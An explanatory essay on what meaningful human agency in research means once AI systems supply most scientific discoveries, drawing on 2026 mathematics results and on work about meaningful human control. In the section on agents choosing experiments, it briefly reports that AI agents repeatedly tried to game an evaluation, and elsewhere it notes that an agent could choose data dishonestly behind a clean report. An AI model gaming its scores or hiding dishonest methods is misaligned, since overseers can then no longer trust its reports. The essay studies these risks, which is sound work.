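# Human Agency in Science When AI Makes Most Discoveries

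## AI's share of scientific discovery in 2026

Human agency in science is the part people play in deciding what research happens and what the world comes to believe as a result. For most of the history of science, every discovery depended on human thought. Computers took over the arithmetic and later much of the data analysis, but scientists still had the ideas. In mathematics, that changed in 2026, when AI systems settled a series of famous open problems, including one that was 167 years old. In several cases, the people involved did little more than ask the AI to solve the problem.

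Research has several stages, and it matters which of them machines have taken over. The first stages are choosing a question, forming a hypothesis (a guess at the answer or how to reach it), and designing and running work that could support it, such as an experiment, a survey of the sky or a long derivation. The later stages are checking whether the result is right, interpreting why it is true and what else follows, and deciding what to do with it, such as approving a drug or dropping a line of work. The stages overlap in practice. For example, a mathematician who cannot prove a statement will often change it. But the stages are still distinct enough to ask who does each one.

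People use the phrase "AI does most discovery" loosely, but it is most useful when it means only that AI supplies the decisive step in most new results. The decisive step is the idea or construction without which there would be no result. AI can meet this definition while people still pick every question and write every paper, but heavy use alone doesn't meet it, even if every scientist in a field uses AI all day.

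AI already contributes to most discoveries in one class of results, solutions to famous open problems. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems, and some help from an AI model, to count how many famous problems were solved each year. About three were solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and thirteen were solved in 2026, all with AI. However, AI's involvement doesn't mean it supplied the decisive step, and one of the thirteen is a candidate theory in physics. A list of famous problems also favours well-defined, long-standing questions over the thousands of ordinary papers that mathematicians publish each year, for which nobody has a comparable count.

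### Mathematics from May to November

Most of the year's results came from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, using tools such as code, search or laboratory equipment. Agents can work in teams, which Pagel compares to research groups: they propose a strategy, break the problem into smaller claims and try to prove each, while some agents supervise others and abandon dead ends. Many of the results also came with a formal proof, written so that a computer program can check every step. The usual program is Lean, a programming language and proof checker that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013.

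In May, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open for 80 years. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used AI to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Most mathematicians had expected both conjectures to be true.

In August OpenAI published ten more results, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how the work was divided. The model produced the mathematical arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, the model translated each argument into Lean, and OpenAI staff took responsibility for correctness. The computing needed to find all ten solutions would have cost an outside customer roughly $2,000. In the same month Anthropic reported a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis from its model Claude. A staff member had made a request about the hypothesis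 itself, and the partial result was an unintended by-product, so no person had chosen the precise question.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, with a million dollars for each. Only one had been solved by the start of 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. The proof shows that it can by constructing a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it shrinks, under a smooth outside force and with finite energy throughout.

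OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail what the staff did. They chose the problems and gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem statement, so that some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others looked for a breakdown. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the staff judged that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result to start from. They told groups to try diverse approaches, and later used another AI tool to collect each group's best insights and share them with the other groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, and the answer came 88 hours after the first agents started. Formalising it in Lean took another 17 hours.

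People steered the agents a lot, but in the way a research director would. OpenAI's account credits no mathematical idea to a person, and the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. Both descriptions are fair, since deciding where to put the effort is part of research. Credit was also disputed, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that critics raised questions about unpublished work by outside mathematicians. OpenAI denied that its staff or agents had seen that work, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models.

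Four weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results from across mathematics and theoretical computer science, produced with little human steering. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's "Pro" setting, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. One of the 372 was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is impractical to compute even a slightly better approximation than today's standard method gives.

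Later in October both companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle that asks whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three variables. Computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with *n* in the worst case, and had built many other results on that assumption. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) presents a faster algorithm and reports that an internal Claude model found the core of it with no human input.

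On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the number of primes up to *n* never strays from a simple statistical prediction by much more than the square root of *n*. This time a person contributed mathematics. In the announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he combined two ideas from a simplified "toy" setting and guided Claude to the real situation that resembled it. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and one of the steps that most impressed him was Claude's. The announcement's timeline covers only six weeks and starts from one of OpenAI's results of 6 October, so the human contribution itself built on a machine's discovery. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean,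 and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the day after the announcement, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reported. A week before the announcement, the forecast date on Metaculus, a public prediction site, was 2035.

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. P versus NP is the still-open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. On the same day three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, posted an algorithm that settles a decades-old question about how to connect the points of a network using links with the lowest total weight. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement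 that the main ideas came entirely from AI "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three then verified and simplified the argument. Their description is perhaps the most telling of the year, because they are university researchers with no stake in advertising a model.

Human input was heavy for Navier–Stokes, close to nothing for most of the October results, and substantial again for Riemann, so it did not shrink steadily over these months. Across these cases, people nearly always picked the problem, and AI usually made the decisive step.

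Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, recorded his reactions on his blog as the results came in. In August, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, he wondered whether he would even want a solution to P versus NP if it meant the end of mathematics as a practice that people hand down to curious children. After Navier–Stokes he wrote that he never again expected to prove a theorem because anyone needed him to, and that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned", a line quoted near the top of Quanta Magazine's report on the mood in the field, *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). The October release affected his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson noted that she could at least feel vindicated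 that it was true, and that everyone who cared about solving crisply stated problems was now in the same position. The Riemann proof surprised him less. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he recalled telling a dinner companion the evening before not to count on its taking years. Aaronson works in one of the fields that AI hit hardest, so his sense of an ending may not apply to fields such as marine biology.

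### Laboratories, telescopes and other slow things

AI is also widely used in the experimental sciences. Jedlička's survey of AI in research, *Quo Vadis?* (2026), cites a count of about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, up by more than a quarter in a year. Jedlička describes teams of agents, such as Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, that read the literature, generate hypotheses, design experiments and criticise one another's proposals while human experts supervise. In "self-driving" laboratories, an AI system directs robots that handle the equipment. Jedlička argues that in the most automated settings, the scientist's job can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

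None of this amounts to AI supplying the decisive step in most new results. Publication counts measure how many scientists use or study AI, not how often it supplies that step. Experimental results also depend on slow physical work. Cells take days to grow, a telescope can look at only one patch of sky at a time, and a trial of a drug against heart attacks has to run until enough participants have had one. If a biologist spends two months of a year-long project on ideas and analysis and the other ten on preparing, measuring and waiting, an AI system that did the thinking instantly would shorten the project to ten months. AI could save more time by picking better experiments, so that the biologist needs fewer of them, and robots can work through the night, but neither can shorten an experiment that has to run for a season.

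On 25 November, the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a theory that would reconcile quantum theory with Einstein's account of gravity, after months of close work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Pagel rightly calls it a candidate theory. A computer could check that its equations are consistent, but finding out whether they describe nature requires measurement.

AI discovery advanced first in mathematics, largely because anyone with the text of a proof can check it without apparatus or waiting, and a program can check a formal proof. During training, quick and reliable checks make it possible to identify which attempts to reinforce. Once the model is in use, the same checks allow failed attempts to be discarded quickly. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get the 372 October results, and Leech and colleagues report that 63% of those were presented as full solutions, or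 about one for every seventeen problems tried. That rate is excellent for mathematics but would be impractical in a laboratory, where it might take a year to find out that a hypothesis has failed.

Lean is only part of the explanation, since just 42% of the October results came with a complete formal proof. Mathematics is also written down in a form that models can read, and it has centuries of precisely stated problems still to solve. Other fields share some of these advantages. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded early in biology partly because experimenters had already measured many protein shapes, which it could learn from and others could use to test it. Software and much of AI research have some of the same advantages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded that the methods behind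 the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including making better AI. The year's results in mathematics support his conclusion, but it is much less clear how far it extends to research whose goals are harder to score.

If AI's role in discovery extends far enough, people will rely on AI systems to do the research that produces the next AI systems. Which research roles can people keep once a machine can supply the decisive step? And if they lose those roles, do they also lose some of their ability to understand what AI is doing and exercise informed control over it?

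## What counts as meaningful human agency in research

A person has meaningful agency in research when their choices change what research happens or what people come to believe, they understand the reasons for those choices, and they could have chosen otherwise. (An "AI agent" need not have agency in this sense.) A person can be present, have formal authority, bear responsibility or do the work themselves without having agency, though these are easily confused with it.

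Someone can sit in the control room throughout an experiment and influence nothing. A dean who must sign every grant application has formal authority, but the signature makes no difference if the dean has never refused one and would not know on what grounds to refuse. People can also take responsibility for research without having had agency over it. OpenAI's staff took responsibility for the correctness of the ten results that the company published in August, although the model had produced the arguments. This is sensible because somebody should answer for mistakes, but answering for an idea is different from having chosen it. Doing the work oneself also matters less than people tend to assume. An astronomer who picks a target and lets software point the telescope has given up nothing important. A technician who spends the day pipetting to somebody else's protocol makes few decisions, despite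 working hard.

### Tracking and tracing

The most useful account of meaningful human agency comes from a debate about weapons. In the 2010s campaigners, and then governments, argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that select their own targets. The phrase won wide support, although nobody had worked out exactly what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Their definition is precise enough to apply outside the military, although Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that there is still no universally accepted one.

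Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of when people are responsible for what they do. On this theory, people are responsible for an action only if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see an injured stranger in the street and know they ought to help, but be unable to make themselves go outside, so their decision-making doesn't respond to a reason they recognise. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions on the machine and the people around it.

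A system meets the *tracking* condition if its behaviour would change whenever the relevant human reasons, or the facts that bear on them, changed. Behaving well in the cases that come up isn't enough. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and labelled new photographs correctly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An AI agent that searches for battery materials could go wrong in the same way. It might give a laboratory suitable materials for months while selecting whatever scores best on a simulator, and nobody would notice until a real battery performed differently from the simulation.

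The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without anyone meaning harm. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders know that those decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon. The equivalent in research would be an AI company that knows how often its model invents data and a scientist who signs the paper without knowing this.

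Neither condition requires a person to approve each step or be nearby. People can be responsible because of an earlier choice, as a drunk driver is because of the decision to drink. A scientist who sets agents running on Friday and reads the results on Monday may therefore have been in control all weekend. Control also doesn't make an outcome good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers is in control of it and is therefore to blame.

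### Three tests for research

With one addition, this account yields three tests of whether a person has meaningful agency over some part of research:

- Difference: if the person had chosen differently, the research or the conclusions that people drew from it would have been different.
- Reasons: the person understands the reasons for the choice well enough to explain them.
- Refusal: the person could have refused, or changed course, at a cost they could bear.

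The difference test comes from tracking, and the reasons test comes from tracing. If an AI agent proposes an experiment, a scientist needs to know why the question is worth asking and why the experiment would help answer it to pass the reasons test. The test does not require knowing what goes on inside an AI model.

The refusal test adds a requirement to Fischer and Ravizza's account. They consider what a person would do in other circumstances, but only to find out what the person's actual decision-making responds to. They do not require that the person could have brought about a different outcome. That is reasonable in a theory of blame, since on their view people can be responsible for what they did for their own reasons, even if they could not have prevented it. But it is not enough to establish whether people steer science. A laboratory director may have a veto that would stop a project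 at once, and so pass the difference test, but be certain to lose the job for using it.

Liu and Xu similarly hold that people must be able to reject or alter an AI system's output in crucial decisions, and that their choices must shape the outcome. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, want a named researcher to answer for every question a team pursues, to endorse it for reasons the researcher can state, and to have "real authority to reject an AI's proposals". They include the last requirement to prevent rubber-stamping. All three tests are matters of degree. None specifies how hard it can be to refuse before refusal stops being a real option, and there is probably no exact threshold.

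### An official, a patron, a laboratory head and an idle user

An official who approves every report an AI system submits may have no agency, even though they are present, have authority and will take the blame. The approvals alone don't settle the matter, because the reports may all have been good. Agency depends on what the official would have done with a bad report, which can be tested by slipping one in.

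Even a careful official can miss bad research. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, a human check can cover only what the reviewer can observe. If an agent chose its data dishonestly and then wrote a clean report, an official who saw only the report would approve it, however closely they read it. That official would fail the difference test for badly done research, even though they would pass it for badly written reports.

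Even a patron who gives ten million dollars to malaria research and never reads a paper has meaningful agency over how much malaria research there is. The money changes what research happens, the patron can explain why malaria matters, and the gift was voluntary. But the patron has no agency over what the research concludes. Agency is always over something in particular, so saying that "humans remain in charge of science" means little until someone specifies which humans and which part of science.

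The head of a laboratory with fifty postdocs cannot check most of the experiments, and she lacks the skill to use some of the techniques herself. But she decides what the laboratory works on, whom to hire and which projects to drop, and she can explain those decisions, so she passes all three tests for the laboratory's direction.

If fifty AI agents replace a laboratory head's postdocs, her own agency need not shrink. It might even grow, because she can more easily stop a project when doing so damages nobody's career. But the laboratory loses fifty of the fifty-one people who made choices about its research. A postdoc decides which odd reading to follow up, tells the head that her favourite hypothesis looks wrong, and may leave to pursue a better idea elsewhere. When agents make these decisions, no person makes them unless the agents bring them to the head.

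Agents may not ask for human input by default. In *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) gave an agent ten research tasks, each running from an idea to a finished report. The agent had a tool for asking the user questions and was encouraged to seek feedback, but it asked only one question across all ten tasks and tended to make assumptions when a situation was ambiguous. When instructed to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and its score fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Each time, an automatic message told it to continue, so the drop doesn't show that a real scientist's answers would have been useless. The agent also ran on GPT-5-mini, a small model now well behind the best, and newer agents may be better at knowing when to ask.

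Human agency also depends on when a system lets people intervene. Emami and colleagues classified nineteen AI systems for science by how people can intervene. In seven, people mainly set the question and judge the finished product, and only four let them redirect the work at almost any point. A head who can only read fifty final reports is in much the same position as the official. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an economy in which human researchers and AI agents would negotiate over scarce resources such as laboratory access and money. If the agents began deciding among themselves which experiments to run, the head would keep agency over the budget and the rules of the market, but she would no longer even choose the projects.

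The weakest case of human agency is a user who types "find something interesting" and waits. Even in the most automated settings that Jedlička describes, the scientist sets an objective, and this user has hardly done that. The user does cause research to happen and could easily have chosen not to, but the instruction contains no view about what is interesting, so the system has none of the user's reasons to track. It will apply whatever standard of interest it acquired in training, and if anyone's choices shaped that standard, it was the developers' choices.

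The user can still gain some agency afterwards. If the agent returns twenty findings and the user pursues one for reasons they could explain to a colleague, that choice passes all three tests. OpenAI's staff did something like this on a large scale when they decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because of one of their agents' results.

### Scientists already rely on work they cannot check

One might object that the reasons test is too strict, since scientists themselves would often fail it. The classic source for this objection is the philosopher Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig says he believes smoking causes lung cancer without having any of the evidence. He has good reason to believe that other people have good reasons to believe it, but this does nothing to strengthen the case that smoking causes cancer. Yet if such beliefs were irrational, people would become less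 rational as their culture learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what it knows. Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson should usually defer to experts, and in matters of expertise "ought (methodologically) not to make up his own mind".

Scientists are laypeople in most of science, and sometimes even in parts of the papers they co-write. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics experiment whose paper had 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then worked through millions of pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the results might require.

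If it is rational to defer to a physicist's expertise, it may also be rational to defer to a machine's. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that some AI systems have proved reliable enough to count as authorities, but that users should weigh AI output alongside their own reasons instead of letting it replace them.

Hardwig's argument doesn't defeat the reasons test, because people can defer to others about a fact and still choose what to do about it. Suppose the laboratory head drops a drug because a statistician she has grounds to trust found that it has no effect. She understands her reason, even if she couldn't repeat the analysis. But her agency now depends on how good her grounds for trust are, and the question is whether people can have equally good grounds for trusting an AI system. The usual reply to Hardwig's comparison is that they can't, because a human colleague can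 answer questions, suffer consequences and give way to another expert.

The point about questions is weaker than it looks. Hardwig thought that a layperson's questions would expose only the more obvious quacks, because it takes an expert to judge whether an objection is any good. AI systems also answer questions, however many they are asked. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) raises the concern that their answers may not reflect the reasoning that produced the result. That is true, but human minds are often opaque to one another and even to themselves, as a philosopher's post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) observes. A mathematician who explains where an idea came from may well be making up the explanation.

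People can also judge a source without understanding the subject. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) replies to Hardwig with the case of a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror knows nothing about the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. This sort of evidence is easier to get for an AI system than for a colleague, because anyone can test a model on a thousand problems with known answers, and few colleagues would agree to such a test.

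Accountability is a better reason to treat colleagues differently. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, distinguishes trusting a person, who can betray you, from relying on a thing, which can only fail. Scientists have always used instruments they didn't understand, but they could trust someone who did understand them and would answer for them, just as people crossing a bridge trust its engineers. With many AI systems, there is no such person. For example, Koskinen describes a small printed patch of psychedelic colours that makes image classifiers report a toaster in almost any scene containing it, and why this happens is still not entirely clear.

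Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, answers that nobody needs to understand how the system works inside, as long as trustworthy researchers have tested it properly. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, the version of Google DeepMind's protein system that scientists came to trust because of strong empirical evidence that it was reliable. This seems right for AlphaFold2. It makes the testers accountable instead of the builders, and the testers have reputations to lose. It works less well when there is nothing to test against, for example when an AI agent proposes the first theory of some phenomenon and the decisive measurement is ten years away.

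Being able to consult another expert matters most. Hardwig would rightly say that a second opinion only extends one's reliance on experts, but it still helps if the second expert makes different mistakes. Fifty postdocs who trained in different laboratories have different blind spots, while fifty copies of one model share most of theirs. Models from different companies may also share some, to the extent that they learned from similar text. The more important reason is that, for each number, one of the 99 physicists knew how it came about. Heidari and Mohseni treat this as the main difference between relying on human experts and relying on AI. Relying on a human expert is acceptable because someone in the community understands the result and others can question and contest that understanding, whereas AI output that no human understands leaves them no such understanding to examine.

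So far people have often been able to fill such gaps. For example, Khanna, Putterman and Song verified and simplified the network algorithm whose main ideas came from AI, so at least three people now understand it. If nobody in some field could do that, every second opinion there would have to come from another AI system, and Hardwig's comparison with ordinary science would no longer hold.

### The agency of a community and of a public

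Hardwig suggested that in cases like the physics paper no single author can say "I know", but the group can say "we know". Groups can have agency in a similar way. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes science as a network in which everyone depends on others and is evaluated by others, so a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. No member has to catch every error, provided the network catches enough of them. A scientific community can therefore pass the three tests for a result that most members take on trust, but some members have to understand the reasons for accepting it, and the community has to be able to change its mind.

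Heidari and Mohseni add that the understanding has to be spread among the human members of a community, who must also pass it on to new members. They consider whether AI systems could count as members and supply the understanding themselves. This may happen one day, since communities decide who belongs to them and who can answer for a claim, and have changed their minds about both before. But if only the AI members understood the results, the human members could use them without being able to contest them.

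A community can also lose agency while each member keeps theirs. Suppose a thousand chemists ask the same model what to work on, find its top suggestion convincing for reasons they can explain, and follow it. Each could have declined, but nobody decided that the whole field should study one question, and no single chemist could have prevented it.

The public has a separate kind of agency. Heidari and Mohseni give the public, through its institutions and the communities that research affects, authority over the goals, priorities and uses of science, and give researchers authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation. The boundary isn't sharp. For instance, how much evidence a new drug needs is partly a technical question and partly a question of how bad it would be to get it wrong. Taxpayers who vote to fund cancer research, like the malaria patron, have agency over the aim but not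 the biology. A project can also involve a lot of human agency without involving the public. OpenAI's staff made consequential choices in pursuing Navier–Stokes, but neither the public nor most mathematicians had a say.

An AI system might one day predict what the public wants from science more accurately than any vote or committee. It could then meet the tracking condition very well, since its research agenda would change with public opinion. Heidari and Mohseni answer by comparing this to an election. Even if a computer could forecast the result with certainty, announcing it would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and then choose. Some citizens would also have changed their minds during the campaign, and a forecast that replaced it would deny them that chance.

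## Choosing questions and judging which are promising

Research questions range from broad to narrow. A government might choose a human need to address, such as reducing the number of children who die of malaria. A laboratory it funds might then choose a problem, such as why the parasites have become resistant to a drug. A biologist there might choose a hypothesis, such as that a certain gene is responsible, and plan an experiment to test it. People could keep any one of these choices while AI takes over the others.

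Scientists call the skill of choosing well "research taste", but the phrase covers two abilities. Predictive taste is the ability to forecast which ideas will work or prove fruitful. Evaluative taste is the ability to judge which results are worth having, given what people care about. A nutritionist may correctly predict that another survey linking coffee to long life will be cited hundreds of times, and still think it isn't worth doing. Someone else may be right that a cure for a rare disease would be valuable, but have no idea which of ten approaches to pursue. Researchers who test AI for taste have mostly tested prediction, because they can score forecasts against what actually happens.

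### How scientists divide the work of having ideas

The most detailed evidence on how working scientists share this work with AI comes from OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. The data covered 580,186 messages from 20 August to 22 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use, and requests to carry out research from start to finish made up 0.4%.

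About 68% of the scientists sent at least three messages exploring or refining research ideas. According to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, scientists gave ChatGPT a specific question to work on in about 35% of these messages, asked it to improve an idea they already had in 36%, and asked it to propose the question in 23%. The remaining 6% fitted none of these descriptions.

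These averages combine early and late choices, where scientists use AI differently. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask AI what to investigate while they are still exploring directions, but usually bring their own question or idea once they are developing something specific. AI therefore has the most influence when a suggestion can do most to redirect a project. Counting messages may also understate that influence. If a chemist asks for ten ideas, likes the third and spends the next twenty messages improving it, the chemist may be counted as mostly refining their own ideas.

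On average, scientists followed up on 31.8% of their requests, and they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. A follow-up was counted when their next message on a scientific task, sent in the same conversation within seven days, asked for clarification, checking or revision. This rate measures scientists' involvement in carrying out the work more than in choosing it, and it measures even that only roughly. It leaves out checks made without sending a message, such as looking up an answer in a textbook, but includes minor requests such as asking for a shorter abstract.

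The findings also call for caution because all three authors work for OpenAI or are paid by it, and the participants had applied for expanded access to its products. 许 (2026) points out in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that nobody could check the message classifications by hand, because an automatic tool made them to keep scientists' conversations private. 许 also reports that Liao considers it a major open question how many of the AI's ideas end up in finished papers. Without that number, the study can show that AI takes part in choosing problems but not how many of the choices it changes.

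Ideas are becoming easier to generate. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that included a survey of more than 600 scientists, found that scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. When a laboratory has more hypotheses than it can test, a good way of deciding which to test first is more useful than another good hypothesis.

### People set the goal and agents choose the experiments

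In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, people left the choice of hypotheses entirely to Claude agents. The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, shared their findings with one another and tried again.

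The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance (0%) and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

The comparison slightly favors the agents, since two people working for a week put in perhaps a tenth as many hours as the agents. More seriously, Anthropic reports that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the agents repeatedly tried to game the evaluation, and that Anthropic acknowledged the task was unusually well suited to automation. Most problems of this kind are much harder to define and measure.

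The rubric turned the researchers' evaluative taste into a number, so the agents needed only predictive taste. But the score measured success in a smaller experiment, while the researchers presumably wanted a method that would help with the models people actually use. Whoever writes the score therefore has great influence over what the agents do, but only to the extent that they manage to write down what they want. They also need to keep checking the work afterwards, because a score of 97% gives an agent no sign that anything is missing.

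Anthropic also tested smaller choices, using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 beat the person 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat the person 64% of the time. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong. The rise over five months is better evidence that the models improved, because they all faced the same moments, but it still depends on Claude's judging.

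Anthropic concludes that people still have an advantage, "for now", in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It suggests that research taste may be another skill that AI systems are bad at for a time and then get good at.

### Forecasting which ideas will work

The evidence since 2025 mostly supports that suggestion for predictive taste. An early study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025), tested whether language models could predict which of two competing ideas for reaching a research goal would score better on a set of standard tests. Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that found relevant papers. But a system that Wen and colleagues trained for the task beat human experts.

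The experts were 25 specialists in language processing, who judged 45 pairs of ideas. Each human prediction pooled the judgments of five experts, who together spent a little over 45 minutes on it, or about ten minutes each. A research group might argue about such a question for weeks, and 45 pairs is a small sample, but the experts were making forecasts about their own field. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extended the approach to 11,488 pairs and used much smaller models. These models were close to chance without training but could forecast the winner after it. Models seem able to learn this kind of predictive taste from a record of what worked.

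Picking the better of two ideas is easier than deciding what to try next, seeing what happens and deciding again. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this longer process on eight AI research problems. To separate taste from programming skill, they had each model act only as the researcher, describing experiments in words, while the same coding agent carried them all out. Each attempt got 40 hours on a single high-end AI chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem became the standard.

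Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing a researcher needs:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing the expert needs to reach a given score}}{\text{computing the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

If an expert reaches a given score in 20 hours and a model reaches it in 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Frontier models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

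On problems of this sort, a model now chooses experiments better than the best of a few good human researchers, though without much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model look for ideas with at least one component that did not exist in the literature. It found none among 540 of the models' submissions and none among the human submissions, which mostly combined known methods. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip isn't enough for anyone to invent something, or perhaps most useful research is less inventive than researchers think.

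The models also had help that scientists often lack, because every problem came with a quick, accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the older Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human attempts, the experts began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated it. One of the leading models rarely did this. The benchmark also doesn't test the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of taste.

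Models have done less well at judging research outside AI. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated ideas that AI had generated from their own papers. Leading models' predictions of these ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) asked ten models to judge the research taste in 300 published articles from six disciplines. Several scored between roughly 20 and 33 without tools, and the best of these reached only about 50 with them, a D on the benchmark's scale.

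Training closes some of this gap. A fairly small model that learned from the scientists' ratings beat the leading models by up to 27%, and was about as consistent with them as human peer reviewers are. But Evans found that scientists favour ideas that resemble their own and prefer a likely idea to a novel one. A model that predicts their ratings well will have learned these preferences too.

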